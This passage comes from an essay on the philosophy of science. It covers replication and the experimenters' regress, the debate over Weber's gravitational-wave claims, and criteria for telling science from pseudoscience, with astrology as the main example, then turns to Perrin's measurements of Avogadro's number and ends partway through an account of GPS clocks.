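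In 2000, as a spoof, Leonard Leibovici randomly divided the records of patients who had had blood infections between 1990 and 1996, and arranged prayers for one group. Those patients had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before anyone prayed for them. Leibovici later explained that the purpose was to ask whether readers would believe a sound-looking trial of something completely outside the scientific picture of the world. Leibovici argued that nobody should run such trials, because their results cannot really change an infinitesimally low starting probability.

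This is the weakest of Norton's four cases, because the positive results did not repeat well. A review in 2000 found that Byrd's and Harris's were the only positive trials of prayer among five. Another in 2009 judged the evidence from ten trials equivocal, even though it included Leibovici's spoof. A sceptic could therefore reject the claim on the ordinary evidence, without any view about how God would behave. The spoof also suggests how false positives can arise. Leibovici found no difference in deaths, but also compared fevers and hospital stays, and each added comparison made a chance difference more likely.

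### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins raised a more general doubt about replication, which he called the experimenters' regress. It arises when two laboratories try to run the same experiment and get different results.

1. To learn anything from the disagreement, scientists need to know which laboratory ran the experiment properly.
2. Running an experiment takes skills that nobody can fully write down, so scientists cannot settle this with a checklist.
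3. The only reliable sign of a properly run experiment is that it gives the right result.
4. The right result is exactly what the two laboratories disagree about.

Each side can therefore call the other incompetent, and another experiment only gives them something else to argue about. Collins (2018) writes in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that such an argument "can go on for ever".

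The circle is harmless when everyone knows what counts as success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* describes a case Collins studied, in which Harrison, an experienced scientist, had great difficulty building a laser of a familiar type. Nobody doubted that the laser ought to work, and when it did, it could vaporise concrete.

Nobody knew what the right result was when physicists first looked for gravitational waves. General relativity predicts that accelerating masses send out these waves, which should make a large object vibrate very slightly. Joseph Weber began trying to detect them in the 1960s and reported success, but six other experiments found nothing. Collins interviewed the scientists at the time and concluded that the negative results did not force anyone to reject Weber's claim, because the critics' experiments might have been flawed. Other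 specialists had criticised five of the six. Collins says the dispute ended because one of the critics, Richard Garwin, persuaded everyone to regard Weber's results as flawed instead. According to Nautilus, physicists had reached a consensus against Weber by 1975.

Collins's conclusion fits the symmetry principle, the rule that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Feiten explains in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that sociologists following a weaker programme had looked for social influences only on false beliefs. Collins defends the symmetry principle as a matter of method, because a sociologist who can always answer "they believed it because it was true" has little reason to investigate how they came to believe it. Collins had originally hoped to prove that the physical world is a social construct, but decided by 1981 that nobody could prove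 this.

In September 2015, physicists detected gravitational waves with interferometers, a much more sensitive kind of instrument. Collins had followed the field for more than forty years and concluded within days that this was "the real thing". As a sociologist, though, Collins still has to leave the waves' existence out of any explanation of why physicists accepted the detection.

This is a sensible rule for a historian, since the scientists in a dispute cannot use its outcome as evidence. But an outsider who wants to know whether a belief tracks the truth needs to know whether physicists would still have announced a detection in 2015 if no wave had arrived, and no explanation that leaves out the wave can answer that. Collins accepts that his method leaves open whether nature forces our conclusions on us in the long run.

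The physicists had rehearsed with a test much like Ray Hyman's reversed palm readings. Twice, insiders secretly put a fake signal into the detectors' data to see how the analysts would interpret it. Collins observed that the analysts had to agree among themselves about what the data meant, and that they relied on assumptions nobody could prove. Their conclusions could still track the signal, because people who reach a decision by argument and compromise can decide differently when the data are different.

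### Checking the instrument

Collins's main opponent has been Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher who thinks scientists can check an experiment without knowing the disputed result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which Franklin co-wrote, lists ways to do this. Physicists can calibrate a new spectrometer by checking that it reproduces the known spectrum of hydrogen. They can inject fluid into a cell under a microscope and see whether the cell changes shape as expected. They can look for the same structure with microscopes that work on different physical principles, or eliminate the plausible sources of error one by one. None of these checks guarantees a correct result, and physicists usually combine several.

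Weber's critics checked their results in several ways. They sent pulses of known energy into their own detectors and could see them, but neither Weber nor critics using his analysis could detect such pulses. The critics exchanged data and programs, and they still found nothing when they analysed their own data by Weber's preferred method. Weber admitted a programming error that had created false matches between two detectors, and he once reported matching signals in data that two detectors had recorded four hours apart.

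It was also widely believed that Weber tried many thresholds and formulas on the same data until a peak appeared. Collins recorded this from one of Weber's critics, who had not witnessed it. If Weber did this, his method would have found a signal whether or not there was one.

Collins objects that calibration assumes the artificial pulses resemble gravitational waves. A page on Collins's website at Cardiff University suggests that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the calibration. Weber suggested that real waves came in longer pulses, so the critics searched for those and found none. Franklin adds that the case is unusual, because in most experiments the calibration signal is obviously suitable.

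Boyd gives a more general answer to the charge of circularity. Scientists calibrate an instrument with a signal other than the one they are looking for, and rely on procedures that they established earlier. Those procedures rest on tentative assumptions, so they don't give science a foundation beyond doubt, but scientists can revise the assumptions when experimental results count against them.

Franklin's argument about Weber is stronger than Collins's. Collins is right that a determined scientist can always find another excuse, but that does not make both sides equally credible. By 1975, someone who still believed Weber had to explain away the missing calibration pulses, the four-hour gap and six negative experiments, while the critics only had to suppose that Weber had made mistakes, some of which they had already found.

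In a joint 2016 paper, Franklin and Collins recall that they used to insult each other, but say they now agree that social factors play some part in the acceptance of scientific results. This was a real concession on both sides, though it does not settle how large that part is. They still disagree strongly about Weber, but they describe this as an ordinary dispute between historians. Collins relies on interviews from the time and Franklin mainly on published papers, and they have different views of what the scientists intended.

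### When nobody is sure what the effect is

The philosopher Uljana Feest thinks that Franklin and Collins both expect too much of experiments. Her argument, which Potters sets out in *Perspectivism and the epistemology of experimentation*, draws on the dispute over the Mozart effect. In 1993 Frances Rauscher and two colleagues reported that students did better on spatial reasoning, measured with part of the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, after listening to a Mozart sonata for two pianos. *The ‘Mozart Effect’* notes that the improvement lasted no more than 15 minutes. Other teams used different tests of spatial reasoning and found no effect. Rauscher replied that they had not replicated her study, because the music improved only one kind of spatial reasoning and they had not measured that kind.

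Franklin's checks are less useful here than in physics. Calibrating a test of spatial reasoning requires knowing which tests measure the same ability, and psychologists had no well-confirmed theory of this. The dispute still made progress, because it exposed Rauscher's unstated assumption that her tasks stood for spatial reasoning in general, and she gave that assumption up. Critics also questioned whether the effect depended on Mozart, since any upbeat music might have put the students in a good mood.

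No number of exact repetitions could have answered that second question. Feest (2019), in *Why Replication Is Overrated*, explains that direct replication can at most rule out random error, and the sonata would be just as cheerful in every repetition. She does not think conceptual replication solves the problem either. Researchers who switch to another piece of music or another test must assume they are still studying the same effect, which may be what is in dispute. Feest would rather they tested the hidden assumptions one at a time, which she thinks productive research in psychology usually does.

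A scientist can also narrow a claim to escape refutation, and critics complained that the Mozart effect now seemed to occur only in the laboratory that had discovered it. But others could still test Rauscher's narrower claim, because her team published the steps needed to produce the effect. *The Mystery of the Mozart Effect* followed those steps and found no significant effect, and none large enough to matter in practice, so a defender could no longer say that the critics had used the wrong test.

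### Replication without a theory, and the reverse

The historian Friedrich Steinle found that replication has mattered far more in some episodes of science than in others. One of his cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller's 1986 report of a material that conducted electricity with no resistance at 35 kelvin (−238 degrees Celsius). That was surprisingly warm for a superconductor. Laboratories around the world repeated the result, and the two physicists won a Nobel Prize the following year. Nearly three decades later, physicists still had no adequate theory of why such materials superconduct at these temperatures.

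The encyclopedia presents this as a discovery that contradicted accepted theory. Physics World says more mildly that the standard theory of superconductors "said nothing about" materials of this kind. Physicists could so accept the result without abandoning much that they had evidence for. Cold fusion would have required them to believe that well-studied reactions behave quite differently inside a piece of metal. The superconductors also worked in other people's laboratories, whereas even the strongest supporters of cold fusion admitted that they could not get consistent results.

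In the 1650s, Otto von Guericke built the first pump that could visibly suck the air out of a large space. The pump was expensive and complicated, and his descriptions probably did not contain enough detail for anyone to copy it. According to Steinle, people accepted the results anyway, probably because Guericke demonstrated the pump before large audiences. Witnesses can partly replace replication, since they make it harder for an experimenter to invent a result. They are less help against a mistaken explanation of what everyone saw, and they can be deceived by tricks.

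### Does science protect itself as astrology does?

An astrologer could object that scientists apply a double standard. Physicists dismissed Miller's ether wind and cold fusion partly because those results conflicted with accepted theory, so an astrologer might claim the same right to trust astrological tradition and assume that an unfavourable test was flawed. Storms makes a similar complaint on behalf of cold fusion and accuses its critics of "faith-based science".

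Using a theory to reject a result is reasonable when the theory has support that does not depend on that result, and when further tests could have counted against the theory. Nuclear physics met both conditions. Physicists had studied deuterium fusion for years in other experiments, and anyone with a neutron detector could check whether a cold fusion cell produced the radiation that the theory predicted. Norton imagines the physicists replying to Storms that they are taking more of the evidence into account, not ignoring it. The panel that rejected the claims in 1989 also left the question partly open, as it was still willing to see modest funding for well-designed experiments.

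Relativity also had independent support when Miller challenged it. The German physicist Rudolf Tomaschek had looked for an ether wind at high altitude with an electrical experiment and found none. Thirring's objection did not depend on relativity, because a wind that nearly always blows from the same compass direction makes no sense even if the ether exists. Einstein's attitude is harder to defend, because he told a friend that he had not taken Miller's experiments seriously for a minute, nearly three decades before Shankland's team confirmed his suspicion about temperature.

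Scientists can test such a suspicion by looking for the error. Boyd mentions OPERA, an experiment whose team reported that particles called neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, which would have been catastrophic for physics as we know it. The team eventually found a disconnected cable and revised its interpretation. Physicists had reason to look for a fault because the result conflicted with accepted theory, but the theory did not cause the fault they found.

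Scientists also sometimes give up a background theory when results contradict it, as doctors did with the belief that bacteria cannot live in the stomach. In another case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors when they got the value their theory predicted. Because the measurement was important, other physicists repeated it many times and settled on a value that disagreed with the theory. A theory can bias even a very good scientist, and in this case replication corrected the bias.

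The sceptics about prayer have the weakest case in this comparison. Nobody can independently check the premise that divine help would not show up in recovery rates. Leibovici's view that no trial should count makes the denial of such effects unfalsifiable, and scientists accuse astrologers of the same fault. The trials' mixed results give sceptics a better argument.

The test applies to each excuse separately, whoever makes it, and astrologers do not always fail it. The astrologer who explained successful readings of wrong charts by psychic ability offered no separate evidence of that ability. McRitchie's argument about the moon and the ascendant was better, because other people can check it with new data.

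Independent tests rely on background theories of their own, so an error shared across physics could affect all of them at once. Norton's approach does not exclude this, and scientists have certainly shared mistaken assumptions before. But such an error would have to produce consistent results in neutron detectors, electrical experiments and interferometers, which is far less plausible than a bad batch of thermometers.

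An astrologer who wants to overrule a failed test the way physicists overruled cold fusion therefore needs the same kind of evidence. It would have to show a connection between the planets and people's lives without relying on the disputed readings, and skeptics would have to be able to check it.

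## Whether replicability separates science from pseudoscience

Critics of astrology call it unfalsifiable, meaning that astrologers let no possible observation count against it, but they also say that researchers have tested it and found it false. These complaints seem to contradict each other, because it is hard to see how a test could count against astrology if no observation could.

Both complaints can be right, because one is about what astrologers claim and the other is about how they respond to failure. "People born in February are more empathic" is testable, since a survey could find that they are no more empathic than anyone else. If it does, astrologers can give up the claim, or they can say that the questionnaire was too crude or that the sun sign matters only in combination with the rest of the chart. If they always choose an excuse, no result will change their beliefs, even though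 every claim they made was testable.

In *Pseudoscience*, Monton lists five things that the word "pseudoscience" might describe: a statement, a theory, a theory together with the evidence for it, one person's behaviour, or a group's behaviour. A researcher who rigorously tests astrology and a believer who ignores the result are dealing with the same theory, but only the believer is behaving pseudoscientifically.

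Science Musings (1999) describes a list, compiled by the psychologist Ivan Kelly, of excuses that astrologers have made in print. John Anthony West passed over most of the unfavourable evidence in *The Case for Astrology*, saying that the book's purpose was to present the favourable evidence. Another astrologer, Robert Hand, doubted that science could yet deal with the full complexity of astrology's symbolic language. Unlike West's approach, Hand's complaint could lead to a better test if astrologers said what a fair one would look like, as six of them did for Greenberg and Ferretti.

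People were ignoring failed tests long before modern astrology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem* describes Franz Mesmer, a doctor who claimed to heal people by controlling a vital force in their bodies. In 1784 Louis XVI appointed two commissions to investigate. One of them, which included Benjamin Franklin, ran some of the first controlled experiments in which neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was getting the real treatment. Neither commission found any evidence for Mesmer's claims. The Franklin report had a print run of 20,000 copies, but mesmerism still spread, and hundreds of books about it appeared over the following century and more.

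### Popper and the vague prophecy

In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) traces his interest in demarcation to Vienna in 1919, where his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler's experience had now presumably become thousand-and-one-fold.

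Popper then imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save a child. Adler could say both men felt inferior and needed to prove that they dared to act. Freud could say the first suffered from repression and the second had achieved sublimation. If a theory fits whatever people do, its likelihood ratio is 1, so even a thousand cases that fit it provide no evidence for it.

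Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly out of place. Astronomers photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919 and found the shift. Popper thought that if they had found no shift, they would have refuted the theory. He concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction.

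Popper criticised astrologers for being so impressed by favourable evidence that unfavourable evidence made no difference to them, and for making their predictions too vague to fail, which he called "a typical soothsayer's trick". The charge of vagueness fits a newspaper horoscope but not an astrologer who agrees to match birth charts to strangers, because anyone can count the mistakes.

Popper's account of Marxism is closer to what happens after such a test. He thought some of Marx's early predictions were testable and proved false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make the two agree. In Popper's view, followers can always rescue a theory this way, but doing so lowers its scientific status.

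Popper's formal criterion does not capture this. *Science and Pseudo-Science*, Sven Ove Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes what seems to be Popper's last statement of it. Popper says there that a theory is scientific if and only if it is falsifiable, and that this depends only on the logical structure of its sentences. By that rule the February claim is scientific, and remains so however many surveys contradict it. Some of Popper's defenders read him as also requiring people to test a theory energetically and accept the results. This version excludes the excuse-makers, but only because it covers people's conduct as well as their sentences.

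A rule against all excuses would be too strict. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, and Urbain Le Verrier suggested that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 astronomers used his calculations to find the planet, Neptune. When Mercury didn't move as predicted either, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and astronomers eventually replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, falsifiability alone can't explain why it is sometimes acceptable to rescue a theory this way. Both of Le Verrier's proposals were acceptable because other people could look for the planets, and because astronomers eventually gave up on Vulcan.

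### Failures without puzzles

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn thought Popper was right to exclude astrology from science but gave the wrong reason. In an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), Kuhn points out that astrologers in the centuries when educated people respected them made "many predictions that categorically failed". Even the most committed astrologers admitted this, so they cannot all have been using vague language to avoid refutation.

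Astrologers' explanations for their failed predictions were reasonable for the time. They said that forecasting one person's future was immensely complex, that the tables of planetary positions were inaccurate, and that few people knew the exact moment of their birth. Kuhn notes that doctors and weather forecasters still explain their failures in much the same way, and he sees nothing unscientific in that.

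Kuhn found that astronomers and astrologers differed in what they could do after a failed prediction. Astronomers could take new measurements, check old ones or adjust the theory. Each of these tasks was a puzzle, and astronomers worked on them for more than a thousand years. Astrologers had too many possible explanations for a failed forecast and no way to choose among them, so the failure did not help improve astrology. Kuhn therefore classed astrology as a craft, like the medicine of the time. He added that, without puzzles, astrology would have remained a craft even if the stars did govern people's lives. Astrologers would then have been right about the stars' influence but would have had no good way to correct the details.

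Popper replied that astrologers do solve puzzles, so Kuhn's criterion would make astrology a science. He also complained that Kuhn had replaced a rational criterion with a sociological one. Kuhn can answer the first objection, because he thinks people can solve puzzles only if they share a standard for deciding when they have succeeded. An astrologer can work hard to reconcile a difficult chart with a client's life, but if many readings would do equally well, there is no such standard.

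Astrologers could have turned one of their old excuses for failed forecasts into a puzzle to solve. If inaccurate planetary tables and unknown birth times caused the failures, forecasts should have improved as the data did. Computers can now calculate where the planets were at any minute of the last century, and many people know their time of birth. An astrologer could compare forecasts based on recorded birth times with forecasts based on guesses. If the recorded times didn't make the forecasts more accurate, the excuse would be wrong.

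In *Why Astrology is a Pseudoscience*, Thagard (1978) judged theories by their logic, their history and the behaviour of their supporters. He thought it unfair to judge astrology by newspaper horoscopes. His definition of pseudoscience has two conditions. First, the theory has made less progress than its rivals over a long period and faces many unsolved problems. Second, its practitioners make little attempt to solve those problems, show no concern for comparing the theory with its rivals, and are selective about the evidence they consider.

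The definition allows a theory to become pseudoscientific over time. People who used astrology to explain character two thousand years ago had few better theories to choose from, but astrology now has modern psychology as a rival.

One of Monton's two objections is that Thagard's definition of pseudoscience requires a rival theory, so Thagard could not call biorhythms pseudoscientific. Believers in biorhythms think that people's lives follow regular cycles from the day they are born, and Thagard knew of no alternative theory that gave a more detailed account of such cycles. Monton thinks the evidence against biorhythms, and the way believers respond to it, should be enough to call them pseudoscientific. This seems right, since people can discover that a theory is false before anyone has a better one.

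The other objection is a thought experiment. Suppose 90% of the people working on a struggling theory are trying hard to improve it and the other 10% are lazy and selective. Then a murderer kills the 90% at a conference. By Thagard's definition, the murderer has turned the theory into a pseudoscience, which Monton finds implausible. The murder doesn't change the evidence for the theory, but it gives an outsider a reason to stop trusting what the remaining supporters say about new evidence.

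According to *Paul Thagard's Demarcation Criteria*, Thagard's new proposals ten years later included features that a pseudoscience usually has, such as a theory that is neither simple nor unified.

### The statement of 186 scientists

In 1975, 186 scientists, including 18 Nobel Prize winners, signed a statement against astrology in the magazine *The Humanist*. In *Science in a Free Society* (1978), the philosopher Paul Feyerabend asked why they needed 186 signatures if they had arguments. He reported that some of the Nobel Prize winners had declined a BBC interview because they had never studied astrology. He compared their statement unfavourably with a fifteenth-century manual for witch-hunters, because the manual's writers knew their opponents' views and argued against them.

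Feyerabend also thought the signatories were ignorant of relevant science. The astronomer Bart Bok had written in an accompanying article that modern astronomy gave astrology no support. Feyerabend replied with studies that linked the planets' positions to solar activity, and solar activity to radio reception and electrical changes in trees. He also cited work in which oysters that had been moved inland adjusted to the tides of their new location, and potatoes kept to a lunar rhythm under constant laboratory conditions.

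Even if all these findings were correct, they would show only that bodies in the sky can affect living things. That would make it harder to dismiss astrology on the ground that no such influence is possible, but it would give no reason to think that Mars in the third house of a birth chart affects how a person communicates. To support that claim, an astrologer would need to show that people with Mars there communicate differently from other people.

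Feyerabend also criticized most modern astrologers. He complained that they had inherited interesting ideas and turned them into caricatures, and made no attempt to investigate new areas or learn more about influences from space. Kuhn and Thagard made similar criticisms. Feyerabend's criticism of the scientists is fair, since people who haven't studied a subject add little to the evidence by signing a statement about it, but the signatories' ignorance does not make astrology any more likely to be true.

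### Laudan's case against any criterion

In a trial about teaching creationism in Arkansas schools, the philosopher Michael Ruse testified that creationism was not science, partly because nobody could falsify it. Larry Laudan objected that Ruse must have known that most philosophers of science had rejected or seriously questioned this criterion. Laudan (1983) went further in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem*, arguing that philosophers should stop looking for any criterion for separating science from pseudoscience.

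Laudan thought that a useful criterion must be both necessary and sufficient. A necessary condition, which every science meets, would let us reject some activities as unscientific, but it could not show that physics is a science, because non-sciences might meet it too. A sufficient condition, which only sciences meet, would let us accept physics but not reject astrology, which might be a science that doesn't meet the condition.

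No proposal has met this standard. Aristotle required certainty, so medieval scholars did not count mathematical astronomy as a science. Its practitioners built models of how the planets moved and compared them with observations instead of deriving everything from first principles. In the nineteenth century, most thinkers accepted that science is fallible and looked instead for a distinctive scientific method, but they could not agree on what it was.

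Popper's criterion is too broad. It counts flat-earthers, water diviners and astrologers as scientific as long as they can name some observation that would change their minds. Laudan points out that many supposedly untestable views "can be tested, have been tested, and have failed those tests", which shows that they meet Popper's standard.

Requiring scientific claims to be well tested also fails to separate science from non-science. Scientists often put forward conjectures that nobody has tested yet, while carpenters have excellent evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint. Laudan concluded that the sciences have no common feature that makes their claims trustworthy. He proposed dropping the word "pseudo-science" and asking how good the evidence is for each claim.

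The word "pseudoscientific" has misled people. Monton mentions that some people called it pseudoscientific to say that rocks fall from the sky, until others established that meteorites are real. Two people arguing about cold fusion will learn more by discussing the heat measurements than the definition of pseudoscience.

Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, replies that Laudan asked for too sharp a line. Useful distinctions can have borderline cases, and scientists themselves regard some hypotheses as more testable than others. He gives the example of creationists who believe the earth is only a few thousand years old. Their claim is easy to test, and geologists have refuted it. But its defenders reply that the methods for dating rocks are flawed, without saying why, or that the laws of physics have changed, without any evidence. Some say God made the earth look old to test people's faith.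 Pigliucci thinks creationism is a pseudoscience because of these replies.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that few complex ideas have strict definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example was the word "game". Board games and ball games resemble each other in various ways, but all games need not share any single feature, and sciences may be related in the same way.

Hansson believes that science can be strictly defined if each discipline adds its own detailed criteria. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he describes a pseudoscience as an unscientific doctrine whose main supporters present it as the most reliable knowledge of its subject. A biochemist who makes careless mistakes in several areas is a bad scientist, but one who repeatedly runs sloppy experiments and always uses them to promote the same unorthodox theory is a pseudoscientist.

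Hansson also lists seven common signs of pseudoscience, such as deference to people with a supposedly special ability to know the truth, handpicked examples, and experiments that others can't repeat with the same result. He notes that philosophers agree almost completely that astrology and homeopathy are pseudosciences, although they disagree almost completely about the general criteria. This suggests that the label reflects a real difference. It doesn't show that the difference has a simple definition, so it doesn't refute Laudan on that point.

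### Sciences that cannot repeat their events

Hansson treats unrepeatable experiments as one warning sign among several, but other writers have given replication a much larger role. The philosopher Stephen Braude, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called reproducibility a "demarcation criterion between science and nonscience" in 1979. To be a criterion in Laudan's sense, reproducibility would have to be both necessary and sufficient.

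Astronomy seems to show that replicability is not necessary for science. A star that has exploded in a supernova will not explode again for another team to observe. But several teams can observe the same explosion independently, as they did in 1987, when detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union all recorded particles called neutrinos from one supernova. Anyone can also reanalyse the records, and astronomers can repeat the test of their theory on the next supernova.

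Biologists are in a similar position with evolution, since nobody can rerun the history of life to see whether whales evolve again. Popper once argued that natural selection was not a testable theory, because it came close to meaning only that survivors survive. He withdrew this in a 1977 lecture, accepting that the theory was testable, though difficult to test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many predictions from natural selection have held up in the field and in the laboratory. Kuhn rejected one possible definition of science because it would have excluded evolution and historical geology.

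Replicability is harder to apply to field studies. An ecologist who records how the birds on an island survive a drought can't repeat the drought. An anthropologist who spends a year in a village may learn things that depend on friendships nobody else could form, and the village will have changed by the time a second anthropologist arrives. Replicability is therefore a poor standard for the anthropologist's work, though a good one for a drug trial. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli has argued that how well it suits a kind of research depends on matters such as how much control researchers have over the conditions.

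Another philosopher, Stephan Guttinger, has discussed a problem this creates. If replicability does not apply to every discipline, we need a way to decide where it does. Otherwise a psychologist whose experiment fails to replicate could claim that replicability never applied to it.

Astrology's claims can be tested repeatedly, although an astrologer might ask for the same exemption as the anthropologist because every natal chart is unique. Every supernova is unique too, and astronomers still make general claims about supernovae. Astrologers also make general claims when they apply the same rules to one client after another. If Mars in the third house influences how people communicate, it should do so in the next thousand people who have it there. Researchers can also repeat a test in which astrologers match charts to people, using new people each time. An astrologer who refused to make any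 general claim would escape these tests but would have no basis for reading a new client's chart.

The necessary condition is therefore weaker than Braude's, and it applies to trusting a claim. Work on an untested conjecture can be science, as Laudan said. But an outsider has reason to believe the conjecture only if other people can check it somehow, whether with a new experiment, a new case or an independent record of the same event. Hansson's minimal requirement for science is similar. The validity of the knowledge must not depend on who found it, and anyone must be able to "check or rediscover" it.

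### The same chart every time

Reproducibility is not sufficient to make a field a science either, because astrology also has some reproducible results. Two astrology programs given the same date, time and place of birth should produce the same chart every time, provided they use the same zodiac and the same method for dividing the houses.

Psychologists distinguish between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer, and valid if it measures what people use it to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but gives the wrong weight. Validity depends on the use. A natal chart is a valid map of the sky, which anyone can confirm with ordinary astronomy, but recalculating it can't settle the dispute over whether it is also a valid guide to a person's character.

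The philosopher Hans Radder similarly points out that people can reproduce each other's actions without agreeing on what the result means. In his example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, two people weigh an object in exactly the same way, but one believes this measures mass as Newton understood it and the other believes it measures mass as Einstein did. Western and Eastern astrologers can likewise agree on where Mars was but disagree about which sign it was in.

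An unreliable measure can't be very valid, though. Suppose two astrologers use only birth charts to rate how outgoing the same group of clients are, and their ratings correlate at 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Under the standard assumptions of psychological testing, neither astrologer's ratings can correlate above 0.5 with how outgoing the clients really are, because the limit is the square root of the correlation between the two sets of ratings. If the astrologers agreed perfectly, the limit would rise to 1, but the ratings could still have no relation to how outgoing the clients are, because both astrologers might be applying the same false rule.

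A test of validity must be able to show that a reading is wrong. Researchers therefore have to compare the reading with something that does not come from the chart, such as ratings by the client's friends. They also have to keep the client's knowledge of astrology from affecting the comparison, because that knowledge seems to have affected the results of the study of sun signs and outgoing people.

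A result can be repeatable and valid without belonging to a science. Two carpenters who each glue and break a hundred mitre joints will get much the same results, but that doesn't make them scientists.

### Predictions that could fail

A weaker form of Braude's criterion helps an outsider decide whom to believe, even though replication does not define science. Other people should be able to test a claim's predictions repeatedly, under conditions where the predictions would probably fail if the claim were false. Its proponents should also respond to failed predictions by looking for the fault, changing the claim or giving it up.

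Both parts are necessary for the beliefs to track the truth. The first makes a success count as evidence. Without the second, readers of the results can still learn from the test, but outsiders can learn nothing from what the supporters believe. This also answers Popper's complaint about sociological criteria, because how supporters behave affects whether their agreement is evidence for a claim, even though it doesn't affect whether the claim is true.

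Individual scientists need not be especially open-minded. Dayton Miller defended his claim to have detected an ether wind, and Joseph Weber his claim to have detected gravitational waves, long after most of their colleagues had stopped believing them. Hansson cites the philosopher Tom Settle, who argued that science differs from magic because mutual criticism is built into its institutions. A magician may be as rational as a scientist but has no colleagues whose job is to find mistakes.

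Astronomers meet this standard when they study supernovae, and so do carpenters when they test joints, but many respectable scientific conjectures do not meet it yet. The standard therefore separates claims that an outsider has reason to trust from claims that still need evidence, which is the distinction Laudan wanted to keep. Astrologers could meet it too if they published precise predictions, let sceptics test them and dropped every rule that failed, although most of their rules might fail.

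## How tested findings accumulate into settled knowledge

Scientists test many findings by using them. They seldom repeat an established experiment, but they use its result as a tool or a premise in later work. If the result is wrong, that work tends to fail, so scientists can discover the error even if nobody repeats the original experiment.

Suppose the chemist's liquid is alcohol, which boils at 78 degrees. A distiller relies on the gap between that and water's boiling point of 100 to separate the two, and a student uses the 78-degree figure to check whether a sample is pure. If alcohol really boiled at 90, the still would run badly and pure samples would seem contaminated. The distiller isn't trying to replicate anything and has no reason to defend the textbook figure.

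This check works only when later work depends on the finding closely enough for an error to matter. A paper that merely cites a finding does not test it, since the paper's results would have been the same if the finding were false. When dependent work does fail, someone also has to trace the failure to its source, which can take years because a failed project usually has many possible causes.

### Counting molecules

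At the end of the nineteenth century, some eminent scientists still doubted that atoms existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the French chemist Marcelin Berthelot objected to atomism, and many French scientists thought science could offer knowledge only of what people can observe. Avogadro's number is the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 18 grams of water, so it can be measured only if molecules exist. Jean Perrin, a physicist in Paris, helped end the dispute by measuring it.

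Perrin worked with microscopic grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, suspended in water. Grains this small never come to rest. They jitter about in what scientists call Brownian motion, which Perrin (1910), in *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality*, explained by collisions with water molecules. If that is right, the grains should thin out with height, as air does on a mountain. *Perrin, Einstein, and Avogadro's Number* (2019) describes how Perrin used this thinning to calculate the number. In its simplest form the calculation is

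*N* = *RT* ln 2 / (*mgh*)

Here *N* is Avogadro's number, *R* is a constant known from ordinary experiments on gases, *T* is the absolute temperature and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The mass *m* is the mass of one grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, and *h* is the height over which the number of grains falls by half. In one series of Perrin's measurements, *h* was about 30 micrometres. In a column of oxygen it would be about five kilometres, because an oxygen molecule is much lighter than a grain of resin.

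Perrin also tracked how far single grains moved. *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* gives the equation Albert Einstein had derived for this in 1905. The average squared distance a grain moves in a given time depends on the temperature, the viscosity of the water, the radius of the grain and Avogadro's number. Anyone who measures the other quantities can therefore calculate Avogadro's number.

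In his book *Les Atomes* (1913), Perrin listed thirteen estimates, his own and other people's. They include these:

| What was measured | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Thinning of resin grains with height | 6.83 |
| Wandering of resin grains | 6.88 |
| Blue light scattered by the sky | 6.0 |
| Spectrum of light from a hot body | 6.4 |
| Helium given off by radium | 6.4 |

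All thirteen of Perrin's values for Avogadro's number lay between 6.0 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.022 × 10²³. To do the calculations, Perrin had to assume that molecules exist, but that assumption did not force the values to agree.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely this agreement would be by chance. Several of the estimates share a method, so the calculation counts only six as independent. It assumes that, if molecules did not exist, each estimate could have fallen anywhere within the same tenfold range, with chances spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All six would then fall within a range as narrow as 6.0 to 7.5 about once in 21,000 tries.

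A shared flaw is also hard to imagine. A physicist who misjudges the size of a resin grain will get the wrong answer from its movement, but that mistake has no effect on the volume of helium that collects above a sample of radium. Varied evidence guards against shared errors better than repetition does, and these methods differ from each other far more than most replications can. According to the encyclopedia, leading scientists who had doubted atoms came to accept them one after another.

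### Clocks in orbit

Perrin and his colleagues set out to measure Avogadro's number. In satellite navigation, people test a piece of physics every day without meaning to.

A GPS receiver works out its position by comparing the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so the satellites' clocks have to be extremely accurate. According to Einstein's theory of relativity, these clocks should run at a different rate from clocks on the ground. Their speed of about 4 kilometres per second should slow them by about 0.8 parts in ten billion, while the weaker gravity at their height of about 20,000 kilometres should speed them up by about 5.3 parts in ten billion.

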